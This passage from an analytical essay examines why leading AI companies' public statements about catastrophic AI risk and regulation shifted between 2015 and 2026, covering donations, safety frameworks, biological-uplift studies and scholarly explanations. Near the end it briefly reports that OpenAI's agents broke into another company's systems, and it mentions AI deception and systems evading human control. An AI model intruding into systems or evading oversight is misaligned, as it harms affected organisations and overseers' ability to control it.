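| Public First Action | More regulation of AI | Anthropic | $20 million |
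| A super PAC supporting Trump | Support for the president | Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $25 million |

OpenAI itself gave nothing. Around the time of Anthropic's donation, in February 2026, Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not contribute to such committees or to political nonprofits, though employees could support whom they liked. He told Gold that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its own political spending, and that AI policy should transcend "partisan politics". Neither reason is a disagreement with Leading the Future. Brockman helps run OpenAI as its president, and his donations are evidence of what he wants, but they do not commit the company to anything. OpenAI can therefore remain formally neutral while he and its investors fund the campaign.

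Leading the Future paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its donors say they object to states regulating AI, and choosing Bores as their first target is consistent with that. The RAISE Act resembles SB 53, so he would be an odd first target if they objected only to audits and liability of the kind in SB 1047. Their stated objection would be more credible if they had worked as hard for a binding federal law.

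Meta spent its own money, so its donations are better evidence of company policy than Brockman's are of OpenAI's. One of its committees is for California, and Meta launched it within weeks of calling SB 53 a step in the right direction. Meta gave up nothing by praising a bill that was about to become law, but it put tens of millions of dollars into the committee, so the committee is the better guide to which rules it wants from the next legislature.

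Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while others wrote the rules, and that it wanted "real transparency" from the companies building the most powerful models. Its $20 million was at most a fifth of what Leading the Future's donors had given. It gave the money while Congress was working on national AI rules and after David Sacks had accused it of seeking regulatory capture, so asking for regulation lost it some goodwill as well as money. A company gains from doing that only if the rule is worth more to it than the rule will cost. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so a transparency law would cost it little, and it may benefit partly because its competitors would have to do the same.

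## What the firms said about the danger itself

The companies' positions on state laws and their leaders' political donations do not settle whether anyone changed their mind about the danger, because a company can believe that AI could kill millions of people and still oppose every bill that might bind it. The leaders' statements from before governments planned to regulate frontier AI are better evidence, as are the tests the companies ran on their own models.

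### Altman's warnings in 2015

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He wrote two blog posts that year, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. The first opens with the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Senator Blumenthal read to him eight years later.

Altman thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than hatred, while pursuing some other goal that needed the same resources. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria even though we bear them no ill will. He did not know when the danger would arrive. Progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or be so gradual that people barely noticed. But he thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to ignore the threat because it seemed far away.

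In the second post, he asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of such systems. "We'd need a new agency to do this," he wrote. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers with no network connection and let outsiders review parts of their code.

He also answered the objection that regulation would let another country develop the technology first, which he would raise himself ten years later. He doubted that "a little bit of regulation" could overcome American companies' head start. By 2025 that head start was much smaller, so he could change his answer without changing his view of the danger. His later dislike of regulation was not entirely new either, since he wrote in the same post that technology is often over-regulated.

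In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would appear first. He added that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to safety research (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). The remark about the end of the world sounds like a joke, but Altman was making the same point in private. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first, and he proposed a project that would support regulation. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

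Altman had no AI company to protect when he wrote the posts, and no legislature was considering the rules he wanted. He may have hoped to attract attention or recruits, but the posts are hard to read as a lobbying tactic. They also show that his idea of an agency predated his 2023 Senate testimony.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks after Altman's 2023 Senate hearing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

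Meta's executives did not sign the statement, as the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed but Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta, had not. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories but found none from Amazon or Hugging Face.

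The extinction statement does not mention any rule or commit anyone to slow down, so a person could sign it and oppose every law. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, listed 19 leading AI executives and investors and found that 18 had not signed the letter, which he takes as a sign that they disagreed with the focus on safety. But five people on his list signed the extinction statement: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Scott and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. They were willing to say that AI might cause extinction, but not to call for a pause that would have delayed their companies' work and cost them money.

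### Meta and Anthropic

The leaders of Meta and Anthropic disagreed about extinction from the start, and neither side moved much.

Meta's leaders rejected the idea of an AI takeover more firmly than the danger of people misusing AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of a takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical", according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. In April 2024 he said he did not think that anything he or others were working on for the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such fears "complete B.S." that October. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, also quotes Zuckerberg as worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling a very strong AI. He thought it made "a lot of sense" to focus on biological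 weapons, but he described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk.

Zuckerberg's private remarks seem to match his public ones. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as retold in Obsolete, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to stop talking about the danger because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. So he had regulation in mind nine years before Altman's Senate hearing. He may well have thought the fears foolish, but he also had a business reason to want Musk to be quiet.

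Amodei has been concerned for just as long. Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the 2015 posts. In July 2023, Amodei warned Congress that AI might make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. After the Paris summit, he called the event a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. In 2025, he still warned of threats to "the lives of millions of people".

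Amodei changed his emphasis. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Obsolete considers him one of the most worried people in the industry and finds it notable that even he adopted a more optimistic tone. A year later he described Anthropic's founding principle as "human progress, not peril", though he continued to warn of mass death.

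Anthropic and Meta faced the same bills in 2024 and 2025, and Amodei did not go quiet about the danger, so the threat of regulation does not always make companies play it down. The comparison is limited, though, because each company had a commercial reason to keep saying what its leaders had said before any money was at stake. Anthropic attracts customers and staff partly through its reputation for safety, while Meta released its models openly and had more to lose from rules based on their most dangerous uses.

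### Google and its laboratory

At Google, the message depended on who was speaking. Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and must not repeat the delay in responding. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can be useful or "terribly destructive", and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, instead spoke in Paris about the risk of missing out.

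The Future of Life Institute concludes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not. Neither Hassabis nor Pichai had clearly changed his mind by 2025, but quoting Hassabis from 2023 and Pichai from 2025 would make Google's view appear to have changed dramatically. Pichai had acknowledged in an April 2023 interview that humanity might lose control of the technology, but he did not make it a regular theme.

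### OpenAI's change of tone

Altman's tone changed more than Amodei's or Zuckerberg's. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and OpenAI wrote that it would act as if the risks were "existential". In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and said he expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, did not mention extinction. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society is resilient and adapts quickly.

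These statements do not strictly contradict one another. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can sign a statement that preventing it should be a priority and still expect humanity to survive. But if they talk about the 5% chance of extinction one year and the 95% chance of survival the next, they have changed their message, even if their estimate has not changed.

Altman's softer tone in the November 2023 interview also came before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, so California's bill cannot have prompted the change. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, which could have contributed. Altman had also become the public face of a product with a very large number of users, which gave him good reason to sound hopeful even without pressure from regulators.

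OpenAI as a company remained more explicit than its chief executive. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align them (make them follow human intentions) and control them. It also suggested that further research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

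But alongside this warning, OpenAI argued that nearly all uses of current technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". If superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, it said, society should not expect "typical regulation to be able to do much either", and companies would need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

This opinion about which rules work may be sincere, but it is also very convenient for OpenAI. It implies that today's systems are too weak to need much regulation and that future ones may be too powerful for regulation to help. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed inspections and limits on deployment for those same future systems. The 2025 document doesn't explain why these measures would no longer work.

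### A new view of how AGI would arrive

OpenAI once announced a change of belief about the danger, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It wrote that it used to see the arrival of AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

How developers should exercise caution depends on whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. If it arrives suddenly, they can only practise for it, so they should treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. If it arrives gradually, developers can learn from each release how to make the next system safer, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A company that came to believe this would have an honest reason to dislike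 pre-release approval, since every delay would also postpone what it could learn.

The gradual view alone cannot explain why Altman dropped the licensing proposal. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the company's plans for "continuous deployment" in February 2023, three months before Altman asked for licences, so he held both views at once.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, and so was already learning from each step in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If Brundage is right, OpenAI exaggerated the difference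 between its old caution and its new approach.

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued that OpenAI had left out difficulties with alignment that it used to acknowledge, and that its plan depended on unproven assumptions. OpenAI partly conceded the second point, writing that using advanced AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". Its new view of how AI would develop had made it more comfortable with releasing models, but it still listed the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes.

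### From weak results to stronger safeguards

The best evidence that the firms sincerely became less afraid comes from early 2024, when researchers began to test whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students tasks related to making a biological threat. All could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on accuracy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In a study by RAND, a research organisation, teams posing as attackers wrote plans with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

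Experience with released products was also reassuring, since a great many people had by then used ChatGPT for more than a year without a catastrophe. An executive who had feared the worst in early 2023 could reasonably have been calmer a year later. But these findings applied only to the models of the time and had no bearing on the loss of control over much more capable systems that Altman had written about in 2015.

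On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. They included tighter protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these safeguards in earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. The decision came 22 months after Amodei told Congress to expect a biological danger within two to three years.

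OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It activated extra safeguards as a precaution, although it did not have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Ten months earlier it had rated its o1 model only "medium" for biological and chemical weapons.

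*The Gentle Singularity* appeared between these two decisions. Altman was writing about the whole transition to superintelligence, not biological weapons, so he could believe both that misuse was becoming easier and that society would cope. But OpenAI was rating the biological danger higher while Altman, its chief executive, sounded more relaxed in public. New test results therefore cannot explain the relaxed tone of 2025, though they might help explain the tone of 2024.

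The ratings deserve more weight than the essays because a company that puts a model in a higher category has to pay for safeguards, including filters that sometimes refuse harmless questions from paying customers. But each company designed its own tests and chose its own thresholds, and a high rating also advertises the model as powerful.

### Safety frameworks under competition

The ratings come from the companies' safety frameworks, which changed considerably after 2023. Google DeepMind updated its framework twice in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute notes that DeepMind gave more attention to extreme dangers such as "rogue AI".

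In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. The new version also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the promise in its original September 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

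A reasonable argument for this is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful developers will build the same dangerous systems. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The difference was that its models were now much closer to the point where it might have to keep the pledge. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

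Anthropic's leaders kept warning about the danger in much the same terms while the company weakened its most demanding promise, so comparing only their speeches would miss the change. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's case in 2023 and 2024.

### The people who left OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had then secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. Sutskever, by contrast, said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

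Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities and did not accuse the company of having stopped believing in the danger. The departures are therefore better evidence of a change in the resources OpenAI was willing to give to safety than of a change in its beliefs. OpenAI disputed this account and pointed to its continuing safety work. Leike also had an interest in the argument, since he had competed for resources inside the company and lost.

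The departures also changed who spoke for OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety lists five people from the company among the most prominent signatories of the extinction statement: Altman, Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. By the end of September 2024, Sutskever, Murati and Schulman had left. A company can sound more optimistic in public partly because worried people leave, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

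An anonymous employee of one leading company gave a more favourable view of the founders. Asked in about late 2023 whether the founders took extinction seriously, the employee told Obsolete that "usually it's quite a genuine concern", based on private conversations with "basically everyone relevant". This is hearsay from someone with an interest in the industry's reputation, but it does concern what people said in private rather than to senators.

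### Counting words

Quotations are easy to select, so several researchers have tried to measure the change more systematically. Their results look contradictory at first.

Pérez-Urbina wanted to know how far AI leaders treat technology as the best answer to every problem. He found 32 essays, book chapters and blog posts of at least 750 words, published since 2017 by the 19 people on his list. He kept two from each of the seven most prolific writers, 14 in all. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

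He then labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a technological utopia or acknowledging a risk. He counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave some of them double weight, and subtracted the sceptical total from the enthusiastic one, so a positive score means enthusiasm for technology dominates. The score rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai moved from mild scepticism in 2020 to strong enthusiasm in 2025.

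The score counts acknowledging a risk as one sceptical point and proposing a technical solution as two enthusiastic ones, so it does not measure how much a person fears catastrophe. An author who wrote one sentence warning that AI might kill everyone and another asking for more alignment research would score as an enthusiast, although many of the most worried researchers hold both views.

Pérez-Urbina cautions that differences between an author's texts may reflect the audience or occasion rather than a change in conviction. For example, his two texts by Amodei had different purposes. One is a set of remarks for the Bletchley summit about Anthropic's safety policy, and Amodei wrote the other, *Machines of Loving Grace*, to describe the benefits of AI. Altman's two texts appeared only two months apart in 2024, one in a newspaper and one on his own website. Both came after the licensing proposal,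 so they cannot show how his views changed from 2023.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. It treats related forms, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", as one term.

| Year | Safe, safety | Risk | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 |
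| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a fivefold jump in safety vocabulary on OpenAI's website in 2023–2024. Their yearly totals show a larger increase, to six times the 2022 figure in 2023 and almost eleven times in 2024. These are raw counts, so part of the increase may be due to OpenAI publishing more. Even so, OpenAI kept writing about safety on its website as regulation came closer.

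The phrases that included "safety" also changed. Around 2019, the word often referred to technical research, such as OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of test environments. By 2025, it appeared in phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing". OpenAI was selling products to the public and to businesses, and it had to describe how it tested and monitored them. It could write much more about those procedures without its fear of human extinction changing.

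The two studies are compatible because Pérez-Urbina examined the attitude of a few essays published under executives' names, while Wilfley and colleagues counted words across a whole website. Altman published his most enthusiastic essay in 2024, the year safety language on OpenAI's site peaked. He was describing where the technology would lead, and the company was explaining its safeguards to customers and officials.

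*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) also supports the idea that the companies went on naming the danger. The researchers read 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They found warnings about biological weapons and about systems that deliberately evade human control, alongside requests for light regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about making developers liable for harm. The study is a single snapshot, so it cannot show a trend, but it confirms that a company can describe grave risks and resist strict rules at the same time.

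None of these studies can show whether the writers meant what they wrote. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested how well public texts match views given elsewhere. They studied 348 participants in the European Commission's 2020–2021 consultation on AI rules who both submitted a text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model rated the concern about safety in each text from 0 to 5. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the same participants' survey answers.

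Unlike the other groups, business associations expressed more concern about AI in their public texts than in the survey, by about one point. The consultation took place well before ChatGPT, and the model rated how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey measured how strongly people felt it. So the gap does not prove insincerity, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not claim that it does. But it is a reason to doubt that alarm in a public document is more candid than optimism. If companies sounded less worried in 2025 than in 2023, they may have been understating their fears in 2025, or overstating them in 2023.

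## Explanations offered by the firms, their critics and scholars

The companies, their critics and several academics have published explanations of why the tone changed. The explanations differ in what they lead us to expect from the companies in 2023 and in 2025.

| Explanation | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Alarm, because the technology is new | Less alarm, especially among people who know the technology well |
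| Regulatory capture | Requests for rules that rivals would struggle to meet | The same requests, made more urgently as rivals catch up |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction while legislators work on present harms | The same talk for as long as laws on present harms are pending |
| Party in power | Support for safety rules under Biden | Support for light rules under Trump |
| Rivalry with China | Willingness to accept rules while the American lead looks safe | Opposition to rules as the lead shrinks |

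Critics developed the capture and distraction explanations while companies were stressing danger, so 2025 is the harder year for both.

### OpenAI's explanation

Chris Lehane explained the change on OpenAI's behalf in an Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (13 March 2025). "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," he said. He described a "vibe shift" that came when people grew "more aware and educated on this technology". He also said companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing it.

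Sundar Pichai had used the line about missing out a month earlier in Paris, at a summit that Lehane also attended. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) found much the same message throughout the event.

*Vibe shifts*, published in an AI investor's newsletter, Air Street Press, between Trump's election and his inauguration, made a more detailed case that the facts had changed. It argued that elections had passed without the predicted flood of deepfakes, that AI agents were still too unreliable for most sophisticated crimes, and that many alarming results in safety research depended on convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. It added that governments had set up institutes to test new models, so people who had wanted officials to take the danger seriously had less reason to keep raising the alarm.

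Lehane's explanation fits the public and politicians better than Altman, who already knew the technology well when he asked for licences. Other well-informed people, such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, were still warning about AI risk in 2025. It isn't clear that the public calmed down either. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) described public perception of AI as "overwhelmingly negative" in August 2026, when people had been using ChatGPT for more than three years.

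Lehane was also not a neutral observer. On the day the interview appeared, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. He told Axios that his team's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", which is closer to a political explanation than to one about education.

Lehane has since used the same reasoning to justify greater concern. In April 2026, while discussing jobs, he was still complaining to Fortune (2026) about predictions of "extreme things" that had not come true. That September, he wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He said OpenAI had reconsidered some state bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. This makes his 2025 explanation somewhat more credible, since a company that follows the evidence should sometimes become more worried. But OpenAI's own agents had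 broken into another company's systems in July, which changed the political situation as well as the evidence.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Economists have long suspected companies of using regulation against their competitors. George Stigler showed how small, organised groups lobby legislators for laws that benefit them, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Bruce Yandle added that such groups often have sincere allies. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. A company could likewise profit from a safety rule that scientists support because they have good reason to worry.

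*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less about the technology than the companies do. Officials therefore seek advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy head. The day before, Clark's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) had called it "inherently very scary" that something was happening inside AI systems that nobody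 could fully explain or predict.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) responded more fully on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He wrote that damaging start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also restated Anthropic's preference for a federal standard.

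The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because SB 53 applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, and exempted almost every start-up. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because he mentioned only start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models and so bring it money. Start-ups that train their own models may take business away from Anthropic. The exemption also doesn't help large rivals such as Meta.

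Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence, since one company can't have been behind most of the hundreds of AI bills in the states that year.

Amodei and Sacks argued about this again in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. Sacks replied that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", with companies waiting for approval of their models. Ted Cruz had made a similar criticism of SB 1047 in 2025.

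Kahn sided with Amodei. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about a market in which only a handful of companies can afford to compete, because losing even one would matter.

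### Why would a firm stop asking?

If OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted licensing in order to hold back rivals, they should have wanted it more in 2025, when more rivals were close behind, but they stopped asking for it. Air Street Press made a similar argument about SB 1047. It thought the bill would have hurt the large companies' open-source competitors, so the large companies should have supported it if they were seeking regulatory capture. Instead, they opposed the bill or worked to weaken it.

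Capture could still explain why OpenAI gave up on licensing, because its rivals had changed. By 2025 OpenAI was worried about Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download. An American licence would have bound OpenAI and done little to stop DeepSeek. On this view OpenAI's motive stayed the same, but licensing no longer served it. Nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI reasoned this way, though its complaint that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones is consistent with it. A less convincing explanation is that the companies gave up because legislators kept exempting small developers, which left nobody to burden. Altman had proposed an exemption of that kind himself in 2023.

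Capture can also mean preventing or weakening rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly about this kind of capture. They feared that companies would leave the public with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying legislators, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named companies' management of information. Seven mentioned deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned companies' influence on the media.

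The broader idea of agenda-setting fits both years. In 2023 companies drew attention to models that did not yet exist, and in 2025 to China and economic growth, and either subject could lead legislators away from rules on current products. But almost anything a company says about policy could count as agenda-setting. The interviews also record only what experts thought companies were doing, and don't measure whether those efforts changed any law.

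Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use technical safeguards as "mechanisms of legal influence". Their examples include encryption, synthetic data, and methods for evaluating and aligning models. Companies present these safeguards as answers to worries about privacy, fairness and safety, but can also use them to resist oversight.

If Yew and Judge are right, a company may talk more about safety as regulation approaches because it wants to show that a law is unnecessary. OpenAI's website contained far more safety language in 2024 than in 2022. Its August 2025 letter to California is a good example of the tactic, offering the company's existing commitments as a reason to excuse it from state requirements. But a safeguard's usefulness in lobbying does not show that the company built it for that purpose, since testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons,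 for example, can also protect the public.

Better records would help distinguish these motives. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for remedies, including binding rules on how officials deal with companies.

### The distraction argument

Many critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making.

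He began with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research instead of directly disputing the findings about smoking. Other industries copied them. He argued that AI executives do something new by pointing to enormous future dangers, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

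Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official lists of AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. Elon Musk and some other executives signed the pause letter of March 2023 while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused afterwards. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

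The pause letter is poor evidence of an industry strategy, because most leading AI executives did not sign it. The AI Act is not good evidence of one either, because the final law kept its rules on hiring and education, and Mistral had lobbied for looser rules by playing down the danger of models.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

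- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- Companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Politicians write proposals about future AI.

The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts from real harms, and the conclusion follows. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow, to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply, and that extra money could also fund work on present harms. Executives were prominent in policy debates, but many academics and others with no stake in the companies also signed the extinction statement.

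Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers. The objections are still sound, but they mostly show that critics have not proved the causal link, which may still exist.

In an essay in Obsolete, Garrison Lovely tested the argument that talk of extinction served the technology industry. If it did, the heads of the largest companies should have been spreading it. Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech company to say explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company gained more from the AI boom than almost any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

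A critic could answer that a few famous founders are enough to distract a legislature, regardless of what Bezos says. But the argument would then apply only to those few founders, and at least one of them, Altman, was already warning of extinction before OpenAI existed.

Critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from AI's present harms. Policy did move in that direction in 2025, when the UK government dropped its AI institute's work on bias and the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. But by then the officials responsible had mostly stopped mentioning extinction and were talking about growth, security and censorship.

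People who see the warnings as a distraction can explain why companies went quiet only by adding that the strategy backfired. On this account, warnings about extinction did companies no harm while legislators were writing laws about deepfakes, but became arguments for Scott Wiener's bill once he wrote one about mass casualties. That is plausible, and Lovely's explanation is similar. He thinks founders who had worried sincerely came under pressure from investors and lawyers as their companies grew, and that fear of regulation may have mattered most. Kayser-Bril did not address the change. He described the flood of warnings as continuing in April 2026, in an article published on the same day as Lehane's complaint about extreme predictions.

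### Following the party in power

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, thinks Altman told each audience what it wanted to hear. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) called him "phenomenal at reading the room" and regretted having believed him. Air Street Press made a similar argument about the whole industry, saying that companies "rushed to rebrand themselves as champions of American values" as Trump's return became likelier, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their technology to military use. By the May 2025 hearing, according to a summary that thezvi quoted, Altman was asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a phrase that few senators in either party would reject.

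The dates only partly fit this explanation. Altman had begun to sound more hopeful by November 2023, a year before the election. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in California, which Democrats governed. Marcus recalled that when Altman spoke to senators in 2023, members of both parties seemed eager to regulate.

Anthropic changed its tone but kept its position. In his answer to Sacks, Amodei agreed warmly with a recent remark by Vance, praised Trump's AI Action Plan and mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. He also defended SB 53 and his opposition to the moratorium on state laws. The party in power seems to have affected how Anthropic spoke more than what it asked for. Other companies saw from Sacks's attack what they might suffer for speaking openly about danger, so some of their silence in 2025 may have been caution.

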